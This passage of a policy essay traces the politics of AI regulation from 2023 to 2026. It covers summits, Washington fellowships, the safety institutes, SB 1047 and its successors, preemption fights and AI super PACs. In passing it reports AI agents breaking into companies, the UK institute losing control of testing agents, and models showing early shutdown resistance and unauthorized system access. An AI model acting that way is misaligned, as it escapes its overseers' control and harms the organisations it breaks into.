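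India's AI Impact Summit in February 2026 moved further from frontier risks. The Indian government's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) begins with the principle that humanity should share AI's benefits. Its seven pillars include training people, widening access to AI, and making systems trustworthy and energy efficient. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (2026) reports that 89 countries and the EU endorsed the declaration, and NewsX names the United States, Russia and China among the signatories. NewsX also quotes an Indian minister's claim that the summit had secured more than $250 billion in infrastructure commitments.

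| Document | Safety camp | Ethics camp | Boosters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (October 2023) | Reports on the largest models, tests for weapons and cyber risks | Discrimination, privacy and labour disruption | Innovation, competition and American leadership |
| Bletchley Declaration (November 2023) | Tests of frontier models, "issues of control" | Human rights and fairness | Growth and innovation |
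| AI Act's rules on systemic risk (2024) | Tests, incident reports, loss of control | Bias, disinformation and privacy | Little in these rules |
| Paris statement (February 2025) | "Safe", but few remedies | Inclusion, work, energy use and market concentration | Conditions for innovation |
| AI Action Plan (July 2025) | Tests and research on control, as national security | Several of its terms removed | Deregulation, faster building and dominance |
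| New Delhi declaration (February 2026) | Trustworthy AI | Wide access and energy efficiency | Growth |

The last column is the least informative. Governments have praised innovation and growth for decades, so their use of those words can be explained without the boosters. Few politicians talked about alignment with human intent before 2023, so that phrase is much better evidence of a camp's influence. A declaration that the United States, Russia and China could all sign is also unlikely to be good evidence of which camp is ahead.

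### The fellowships in Washington

The best-known accusation of influence concerns staff. *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon, 2023), a Politico investigation, reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy funded them through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit it had effectively created in 2022, and set aside nearly $3 million for the first group. A 1970 law allows non-profits to pay people who work in government.

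Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who were leading the Senate's work on AI with Majority Leader Chuck Schumer, each had a Horizon fellow. So did Richard Blumenthal, who wanted to require developers of advanced AI to get a licence. His fellow had come to Congress straight from OpenAI.

Bordelon reported two complaints about the programme. Deborah Raji thought a preoccupation with extinction would steer lawmakers away from bias, misinformation and privacy. Tim Stretton, of the Project On Government Oversight, objected to a conflict of interest. Open Philanthropy's main funder, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, had invested in Anthropic, and the foundation had given OpenAI $30 million.

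Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the fellowship didn't pursue particular policies, screen applicants for belief in long-term risks or send fellows to particular offices. Open Philanthropy said it had played no active part in choosing or placing fellows. In a 2022 document, however, the foundation said that the programme would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, but also that it valued ideological diversity and didn't expect any particular worldview. Heinrich's office said the senator made his own decisions, and Young's said its fellow worked on biosecurity and had little to do with AI policy.

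The two sides also disagreed about who would gain from licensing. Raji said only the largest companies could cope with it. Mike Levine of Open Philanthropy said it would burden those companies and spare smaller ones that weren't building dangerous systems. Both could be right, because a start-up that makes scheduling software would avoid the cost of licensing, while one that wanted to compete with OpenAI would face the same cost as OpenAI with much less money.

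Congress never passed a licensing law. Altman had also publicly asked for licences, so a senator could have picked up the idea without a fellow's help. The investigation therefore showed that a safety-minded funder had unusual access to the offices writing AI bills, but not that this access changed a bill. Former congressman David Skaggs asked for full disclosure of where fellows come from, which seems sensible whether or not the access changed a bill.

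Bristow and colleagues record the ethics camp's wider complaint that its rivals were better at getting sympathetic people into influential positions, and note that some on the safety side dispute the imbalance in resources. Zwetsloot would have preferred government to employ its own experts, so that fellowships like his were unnecessary, but Horizon is still recruiting people who can start full-time work by August 2027, according to a notice at Rutgers.

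### Who helped write the order

The evidence about RAND, a large policy think tank, comes closer to proof. In April 2023 Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million to study risks from advanced AI. That month Jeff Alstott, a senior RAND scientist, sent allies a detailed licensing proposal that he said he had shared with about 40 congressional staff members from both parties.

RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, then acknowledged that RAND had helped the White House with Executive Order 14110, according to a letter from the Senate Commerce Committee (2024). Republican senator Ted Cruz, who wrote the letter, cites a Politico report that RAND staff provided "substantial" written drafts, especially for the section on safety. He adds that the order included all six recommendations Alstott had made to Congress. A spokesperson described RAND's contribution more narrowly, as initial recommendations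 for some provisions. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023) links RAND's work to the order's reporting requirements.

Cruz's letter is partisan and also accuses RAND of helping to censor Americans, so its conclusions need some caution. The six matching recommendations would be weak evidence if many experts were making the same ones. But nobody disputes that RAND contributed, which makes this the best documented American example of the safety camp's influence. The success was only partial, because Alstott had wanted licences and the order just required companies to file reports.

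The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) describes an earlier case. While working in the White House in 2021 and 2022, Matheny hired Ben Buchanan from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown think tank that Matheny had founded and Open Philanthropy funded almost entirely. Buchanan became one of the main architects of the limits on selling advanced chips to China, and Anthropic later asked the Trump administration to keep those limits. He told the Examiner that he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff.

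This shows that a funder's network supplied an important official, but it is much weaker evidence of the safety camp's influence on policy, because people who want America to win the race with China also support limits on chips. Moskovitz has since moved his Anthropic stake, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict. Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

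### Boosters in the White House

After January 2025 the boosters had less need of fellows because some of them held government posts themselves. Trump made the venture capitalist David Sacks his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, and Sriram Krishnan, from Andreessen's investment firm, became a senior policy adviser on AI. Sacks was one of three officials who signed the AI Action Plan.

That is more direct than anything Bordelon found in the Senate, where fellows seemed to help write bills but didn't have the final say. It doesn't mean Sacks changed Trump's mind, though. In July 2024, months before Trump appointed Sacks, the Republican platform promised to repeal Biden's order, so Trump may have chosen boosters because he already agreed with them.

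A 2026 dispute is a better test because the president seemed about to do something the boosters opposed. In early May, Fortune's *Trump's AI policy team is on the cusp of implementing many Biden-era* (2026) reported that the White House was considering an order on AI, though Trump's advisers had long criticized Biden's safety efforts as too burdensome. According to the advocacy group Encode, Trump's economic adviser Kevin Hassett said companies might have to prove a model safe before release, "just like an FDA drug". Tegmark had already made the same comparison.

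This probably happened because a capable model frightened officials who had paid little attention to the safety camp's arguments. Encode says that officials were meeting companies about Mythos, Anthropic's new model, and other systems that seemed to pose a severe threat to cybersecurity.

The order seemed imminent in late May. E&E News' *Trump's big AI order could land as soon as Thursday* reported that several national security and civilian agencies would step up their scrutiny of the most advanced models. Trump then held back. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, says Sacks and Mark Zuckerberg played key roles in lobbying him not to sign, though Sacks had already left his White House post.

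After a short delay, Trump signed an order on 2 June. The Conway Daily Sun reports that the order aims to give the federal government access to major new models before their release, to determine whether they pose a threat. Hassett's comparison had implied that models would need government approval, which goes further than access. The lobbying may have weakened the order, though Hassett may also have been describing a stricter plan than the one officials had drafted.

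### The safety institutes after their renaming

Governments also created institutions to do what the safety camp had asked for. In 2023 Britain gave £100 million to the taskforce later renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce, and put the investor Ian Hogarth in charge. Two months earlier, he had published an essay warning about a race to "God-like AI". In November the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a chair's statement from Bletchley, records that ten countries, the EU and ten AI companies or divisions backed closer work between governments and developers. China had signed the Bletchley declaration but was not among them.

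The United States set up its own AI Safety Institute within NIST at the same time. Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center became its head of AI safety in 2024. That August OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the institute test their models before and after release. Christiano's appointment is a documented case of the safety camp gaining influence through staffing, since he was directing the government's tests.

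Both institutes lost the word "safety" in 2025:

| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| New name | AI Security Institute (February) | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (June) |
| What officials dropped | A focus on bias and freedom of speech | "Safety" as the stated purpose |
| What they added | A team on criminal misuse, with the Home Office | Tests of foreign models, and opposition to burdensome foreign rules |
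| What continued | Tests of frontier models, research on loss of control | Voluntary tests for cyber, biological and chemical dangers |

Britain's change came days after Vance mocked "hand-wringing about safety" in Paris, but the government also had domestic reasons. *Code Dependency* (Shearer and Davies, 2025) points to a plan from that January which presented AI as critical to the Labour government's missions, especially economic growth. "Security" is easier to reconcile with growth than "safety", which suggests holding a product back.

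When Britain's AI Safety Institute was renamed the AI Security Institute, it kept most of the safety camp's work. In July 2025 it launched a £15 million fund for research on alignment, one of that camp's main concerns. The ethics camp seems to have lost more, although Oldenburg and Papyshev still list bias and "societal resilience" among the institute's topics after the renaming. In 2026 the institute lost control of some of the agents it was using to test frontier models for hacking ability.

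The American institute changed more. In March 2025 Wired reported that NIST had removed "AI safety" and "AI fairness" from the skills it sought in outside scientists working with the institute, and had asked them to prioritize reducing "ideological bias". Later that year the renamed centre published tests that rated models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, below American ones. Testing, which had been a way to find out whether a model was dangerous, could now also help American companies compete.

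Trump's June 2026 order revived the earlier purpose, but pre-release testing gives a government power over the companies it tests. The Brennan Center, a legal research institute, criticizes the administration for suddenly restricting access to Anthropic's models on vague security grounds. Anthropic had refused to let the Defense Department use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the department had declared the company a supply chain risk. A federal judge found this unconstitutional. When the Commerce Department then restricted Fable 5, another Anthropic model, people asked whether the dispute had influenced the decision. Chan and colleagues had warned about this kind of favouritism.

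## Laws, elections and alliances across the camps

The fights over AI laws and elections since 2024 are a better test than summit declarations of which camps will work together. A declaration can include a phrase from every camp, but legislators have to vote for or against a bill, and voters have to pick a candidate.

### California's SB 1047

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, proposed a law to prevent AI catastrophes. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the threshold in Biden's executive order, if the training also cost more than $100 million. Its purpose was to prevent "critical harms", such as:

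- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure
- harm on the same scale by an AI acting with little human supervision, where a person who did the same would be committing a crime

Before training such a model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down promptly, and write a safety protocol that included tests for these harms. The developer would not have been allowed to release the model if it posed an unreasonable risk of causing those harms. From 2026, an independent auditor would have checked compliance every year. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* notes that developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety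 bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reports that the state attorney general could have held developers liable if models under their direct control caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

Under these definitions, OpenAI would probably have had to report the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, assuming its models were large enough for the law to cover. Reportable incidents included a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", if this demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm. The break-in would not have been a critical harm itself, because it caused no mass casualties and apparently far less than $500 million of damage.

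The safety camp supplied most of these ideas, and the Center for AI Safety's political arm co-sponsored the bill. A California State Senate press release also lists Economic Security California Action as a co-sponsor. The bill included measures for people who cared more about power than extinction. It protected employees who reported dangers and began planning for CalCompute, a public computing cluster that would give researchers outside the big companies access to expensive hardware.

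### Musk and the unions against Pelosi and Andreessen

Hinton supported the bill and LeCun opposed it, according to Fortune (2024). Elon Musk, who owned an AI company himself, called it "a tough call" but endorsed the bill. The Service Employees International Union, the actors' union and more than 120 employees of frontier AI companies also endorsed it. Context, the Thomson Reuters Foundation's news site, reported that Nancy Pelosi, the former Democratic speaker of the House, had allied with Andreessen, a Trump supporter, to defeat it. Jacobin's reviewer notes that Lovely mentions this line-up early in *Obsolete*, because so few other subjects would produce it.

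People with different views of AI could support the bill. Musk cited the risk to the public, while a union might have backed it just to establish that a state could regulate AI companies.

The bill's opponents also had varied reasons. In July, Fortune (2024) reported that the AI researchers Andrew Ng and Fei-Fei Li had joined LeCun in opposing it. Critics said that its language was vague and that developers might be liable for what customers did with their models. They also warned that the bill would hurt start-ups and open-source developers, concentrate power in a few rich companies and help China.

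The objection about start-ups was fairly weak, since few can spend $100 million on training a model. A company that adapted somebody else's large model would have become responsible for the result only if it spent more than $10 million doing so. The objection about open models was stronger. The shutdown requirement covered only copies that the developer controlled, but the developer also had to take reasonable care that modified versions wouldn't cause a catastrophe, which is hard to promise about a model that anyone can download and alter.

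### Newsom's veto

Both houses passed the bill by the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) argued that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous.

He had a point, because the bill fixed its cost condition at $100 million, adjusted only for inflation. A state agency could have changed the computing threshold from 2027, but a dangerous model that cost $20 million to train would have stayed outside the law whatever threshold the agency set. This is a reason for the bill to cover more models, though, and most of its opponents wanted it to cover fewer.

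Newsom also complained that the bill ignored whether an AI system made critical decisions, used sensitive data or operated in a high-risk setting. The ethics camp also tends to judge AI by how and where people use it. But a developer doesn't know in advance what people will ask a general-purpose model to do, and the model that summarizes one customer's emails may help another attack a power station. Testing the model itself therefore makes sense for some dangers, while a hiring program needs to be checked where employers use it.

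Lovely blamed the veto on a pressure campaign by the tech industry. Companies did lobby hard, but Newsom had signed more than a dozen AI bills in the previous 30 days, on what he called "specific, known risks". So some limits on present harms became law in the same month that he rejected the safety camp's main bill. For people who wanted governance first, SB 1047 showed that unions and AI researchers could campaign together. The bill would have put frontier developers under public supervision, but it would not have stopped them from building machines to replace workers.

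### What the later state laws kept

Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower bill by Wiener. In December 2025 New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act, whose lead sponsor in the state assembly was Alex Bores. She and the legislature agreed on amendments that brought it closer to SB 53.

| Provision | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
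| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours |
| New whistleblower protections | Yes | Yes | No |
| Yearly independent audit | Yes | No | No |
| Ability to shut models down | Yes | No | No |
| Ban on releasing unreasonably risky models | Yes | No | No |

The later laws mostly kept the duties to disclose information and dropped the duties to take action. A developer has to publish a safety plan and follow it, but the state doesn't decide whether the plan is good enough. Under SB 53, the maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and the heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. For these developers, a single fine is less than 0.2% of annual revenue.

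Whistleblower protection may have survived in California partly because companies didn't fight it. In August 2024, The Markup (2024) found that Meta, Microsoft and Google had said little about it in their long letters to lawmakers, while opponents attacked the testing requirements.

Illinois considered its own frontier AI bill, SB 315. Leicht says accelerationists in the state asked for rules about how companies deploy AI, and he regards that request as a euphemism for shielding developers from liability.

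Even the narrower approach could fail. Utah's HB 286, by the Republican Doug Fiefia, would have required published safety plans and incident reports within 15 days, and given whistleblowers a right to sue. The White House told the state senate's Republican leader that the bill was "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill passed a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate. Fiefia then challenged a sitting Republican senator in a primary and won by 69.5% to 30.5%, so the White House's opposition to his bill evidently didn't turn most Republican primary voters against him.

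Laws on present harms were also weakened. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 required care to avoid discrimination by systems that make important decisions about people, such as whom to hire. Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued to block it. Colorado replaced it in May 2026, before any court had ruled, with a law that mainly requires notice. The privacy group EPIC said the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

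For reformers, these laws are a modest gain. The public can now compare a company's conduct with its written plan, which makes later enforcement easier. But the laws still let companies decide whether to build a model, which is the decision reformers most want to take away from them.

### The moratorium that lost 99 to 1

The industry has responded to state AI laws by seeking preemption, in which a federal law overrides them. In May 2025 the House of Representatives included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws in President Trump's tax and spending bill. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026).

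The opponents of the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws had little else in common. Forty attorneys general from both parties wanted to keep protecting consumers, and 17 Republican governors defended states' rights. Child safety groups worried about chatbots and faked sexual images. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, wanted to protect her state's musicians from AI imitations. Safety advocates, unions and civil rights groups also opposed the moratorium. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called ten years far too long for a technology changing so quickly.

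The Senate vote to remove the moratorium on state AI laws is the best example of the camps combining. It was an easy case, because someone who feared extinction and someone who feared biased hiring software could both vote to keep state laws without agreeing on what those laws should say. Senators also felt less strongly than the margin suggests, since even Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main supporter in the Senate, voted to remove it once it was certain to lose.

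Its supporters soon tried other routes. Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Republicans were circulating new language by November. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) covers the later attempts.

| Date | Attempt | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Trump's Executive Order 14365 | Set up a Justice Department team to challenge state laws, and deny some broadband money to states with "onerous" ones |
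| March 2026 | White House legislative framework | Ask Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" |
| July 2026 | Proposed statement by the Federal Trade Commission | Treat laws like Colorado's as overridden where they conflict with federal regulation |
| July 2026 | The FRONTIER Act, a House bill | Set federal safety rules, and bar states from adding their own on the same subjects |

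EPIC argues that neither the president nor the commission can cancel a state law without Congress. Even if that is right, a lawsuit or the threat of losing money can make a state back down, as Colorado may have done.

### From a ceiling to a floor

The FRONTIER Act differs from the moratorium mainly in that it would replace state rules with federal ones. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote the bill and released an earlier draft in June. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's objection that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. That month, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter opposing a House draft's three-year freeze on state laws. They predicted that companies would use the freeze to get courts to strike down state measures.

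The version introduced on 23 July covered developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. It would have barred states from imposing new duties on AI developers on risk transparency, outside audits or incident reports. States could still have protected minors and regulated the people who use AI.

After the midterm elections Trahan proposed "floor preemption", which would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. If Congress gave companies 15 days to report an incident, New York's 72-hour rule would survive, while another state's 30-day rule would be overridden. It would be harder to decide whether a state law was weaker if it required faster reports but covered fewer kinds of incident.

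The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a tech trade group, estimates that overriding state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue that its economist expects from companies adopting AI faster, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the association's assumption about adoption. Its count of state laws is more informative. Legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, so the patchwork of state laws that companies complain about is real but much smaller than the number of bills suggests.

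The association's president, Matt Schruers, debated Fiefia and EPIC's Alan Butler on 1 December. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that all three thought AI needed more oversight. Schruers pointed to states that require companies to check users' ages but restrict the personal information they can use to do it. Fiefia would leave fraud, deepfakes and children's safety to the states and have the federal government handle catastrophes that cross state lines. That division would roughly match the concerns of the ethics and safety camps, though a state might still want its own catastrophe rules while Congress had none.

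These fights gave reformers more time, because states kept the right to legislate. The states could lose that right in exchange for a federal law that covers audits and incident reports but not jobs or ownership.

### Alex Bores and the super PACs

Preemption was also at stake in the 2026 elections. Leading the Future, set up in August 2025, supports light federal regulation. It is a super PAC, a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections provided it doesn't give the money to candidates or coordinate with them. Its backers include Andreessen, his partner Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First, which wants stricter rules, gets much of its money from Anthropic.

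The reported sums are uncertain. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*, which reviewed federal filings, reports that donors had given Leading the Future $125 million and Public First Action $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. But *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) attributes the $125 million to the Leading the Future network's own accounting and says its main committee's filing showed $50.3 million raised directly. The network also includes a non-profit that can run issue advertisements without disclosing its donors.

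Leading the Future chose Bores as its first target when he ran for Congress in Manhattan. It was copying Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent more than $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown in 2024 to warn politicians against opposing the industry. In June 2026 Bores lost the Democratic primary to Micah Lasher, 39% to 35% with most of the votes counted, according to Transformer's *What Alex Bores' defeat tells us about AI politics*.

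Super PACs that favoured AI safety spent more than $19 million supporting Bores. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against him, and Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, gave at least $10 million to back Bores's main opponent, Lasher. On these figures, outside money on the two sides was close to even, so the result looks like less of a poor return for the safety camp than the super PAC spending alone suggests. Lasher also had the support of the governor and the retiring congressman.

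The attacks may have helped Bores by making him famous, but nobody can say how much. On Kalshi, a prediction market, his chances rose from 10% when Leading the Future entered the race to 31% on the day before the vote. Lasher's chances also rose, from 61% to 68%, so both men must have gained at the expense of other candidates.

The contest also made it hard to tell who was standing up to the industry. Bores blamed his defeat on "a handful of oligarchs", while Lasher promised not to take instructions from either of "the two big AI companies" that had taken an interest in the seat. Bores wanted independent tests of frontier models and a tax on AI to compensate displaced workers, which put him closer to the reformers' programme than most candidates. But he depended heavily on money from Anthropic, which is trying to build the technology the reformers want to stop, and one of Transformer's readers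 complained that he would have more credibility without the company's millions.

### The November midterms

In November the Democrats won both houses of Congress. *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV Profit, compares the records of the two networks, Public First and Leading the Future. Public First supplied its own spending figure, and two races involving Leading the Future's candidates were still undecided at the time.

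| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spent on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Congressional candidates elected | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |
| Spent on Bores's race | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

Leading the Future had a higher success rate than Public First (85% to 59%), but its higher rate means little because it backed many candidates in safe seats. Several of its riskier choices lost. Its network and a closely linked committee spent between $4.1 million and $4.8 million, depending on the report, to support Senator Darline Graham, a South Carolina Republican. She lost in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points.

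Public First helped elect Wiener and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's original AI law. This suggests that safety money doesn't go only to people worried about extinction. Public First also helped Representative Valerie Foushee of North Carolina survive a primary challenge from Nida Allam, a progressive. Foushee supports regulating AI, so backing her fit Public First's aims, but the race shows that the safety camp's donors and the left can back opposing candidates.

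Both networks mostly avoided competitive races in the autumn. According to an Intercept analysis relayed by HR NEWS, they had put $50.7 million into primaries and only 5% of their direct spending into contested general elections. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports the same retreat. Brockman had withdrawn a planned $25 million donation after OpenAI employees objected. So neither network should get credit for the Democratic victory.

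Voters did care about AI, though perhaps not for the reasons that interest the camps. In an exit poll, 56% said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Mentioning AI in the question probably made it seem more important than it was when people chose a candidate. The question also combined AI with data centres, so someone angry about an electricity bill could answer yes without any view about superintelligence. Voters in 43 cities also supported limits on data centres.

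Reformers can take some encouragement from these results. Many Democrats won after campaigning against tech companies, and Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC founded in June to counter the industry, spent more than $1 million against each of two candidates who lost, one from each party. But voters who oppose a data centre do not necessarily support a freeze. Leading the Future also plans to spend on the 2028 elections, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

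### Promises and bills after the incidents of 2026

People inside the industry also reacted to the summer's incidents. AI employees signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", and Amodei published an essay arguing for a slower pace. The letter is some evidence against the view that warnings are only marketing, since staff have little to gain from slowing their own employers. The White House later announced a voluntary accord with leading companies. It gave reformers much less than they wanted, because a company that breaks it faces no legal penalty.

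Members of Congress have also proposed bringing back most of what the state laws left out, in some cases before the election. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes these plans:

- The FRONTIER Act would require independent audits and let the commerce secretary suspend work on a model that presents "an imminent catastrophic risk".
- Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to be able to shut their systems down, as SB 1047 did.
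- Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, would let victims of hacking by AI agents sue the developers and operators.
- Representative Ro Khanna plans to prohibit models that can improve themselves until federal safeguards are in place.

The ban on superintelligence proposed by Sanders and Casar might cover systems that few people would call superintelligent, depending on how the bill combines its criteria. These criteria include the ability to speed up AI research, get into secured systems without permission and keep running when a person tries to shut the system down. Existing models have shown early forms of all three abilities.

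Officials could also use emergency powers for political reasons. People had already asked whether politics was involved in the Commerce Department's restrictions on one of Anthropic's models, and the FRONTIER Act would give the department more power over every frontier developer. Reformers who want public control would need the law to specify what evidence the secretary must have and how a company can appeal.

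Passing any of this will be hard. Democrats have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so at least four Republicans would have to agree. If Trump vetoed a bill, overriding him would take 290 votes in a full House and 67 in a full Senate, including at least 31 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans. Trahan may also go ahead without Obernolte, who hasn't accepted her changes. A new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus has members from both parties, but Democratic committee leaders were reportedly lobbying against a special panel on AI to protect their own authority.

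The proposals about work are the furthest from what Lovely wants. Senator Mark Warner would use revenue connected with data centres to retrain workers and help employers keep them. That could help someone who loses a job, but it treats replacement as something to compensate people for, while Lovely wants the public to be able to refuse replacement.

### Whether the camps have enough in common

The day before the California Assembly passed SB 1047, Arnold and Toner (2024), in *AI Regulation’s Champions Can Seize Common Ground*, argued that the quarrel between "doomers" and "ethicists" was clearing the field for tech lobbyists. Writing in Lawfare, they proposed policies that each camp could support for its own reasons:

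- more expertise and money for the public bodies that oversee AI
- better science for measuring what AI systems can do and how they fail
- independent audits, with a public body to supervise the auditors
- a government system for recording and investigating incidents
- disclosure of training data, test results and risk management
- clear liability for developers of unreasonably harmful AI

The record since then supports part of their case. Both SB 53 and the RAISE Act include disclosure and incident reporting, and the defeat of the moratorium showed that a broad alliance could win. But a feud doesn't explain the veto of SB 1047. AI safety groups, unions and the National Organization for Women already supported the bill, and the legislature passed it by a large majority, but the governor rejected it under pressure from the industry.

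The camps can also agree on a policy's name but disagree about its content. Suppose a law requires an audit of a model that companies use to screen job applicants. An ethics auditor would compare how often it rejects men and women with similar qualifications, while a safety auditor would test whether it could help someone make a pathogen or would resist a shutdown. One audit could include both, but somebody would have to decide how to divide the budget and which results should block a release.

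Incident reporting raises the same problem. SB 53 focuses on catastrophes, which it defines as events that cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A false arrest caused by facial recognition would fall far below that threshold. The ethics camp would gain little from incident reporting unless the law also covered harm to one person at a time.

Public expertise and measurement are probably the safest common ground, because they are useful whichever danger turns out to be worse. Liability is a more ambitious goal, but the camps may find it easier to agree on now that AI agents have broken into real companies. The Hawley-Murphy bill covers only hacking, so it would not help Adam Raine's parents or a worker rejected by a biased program. A broader bill could help all of them, but would also give the industry more reasons to fight it.
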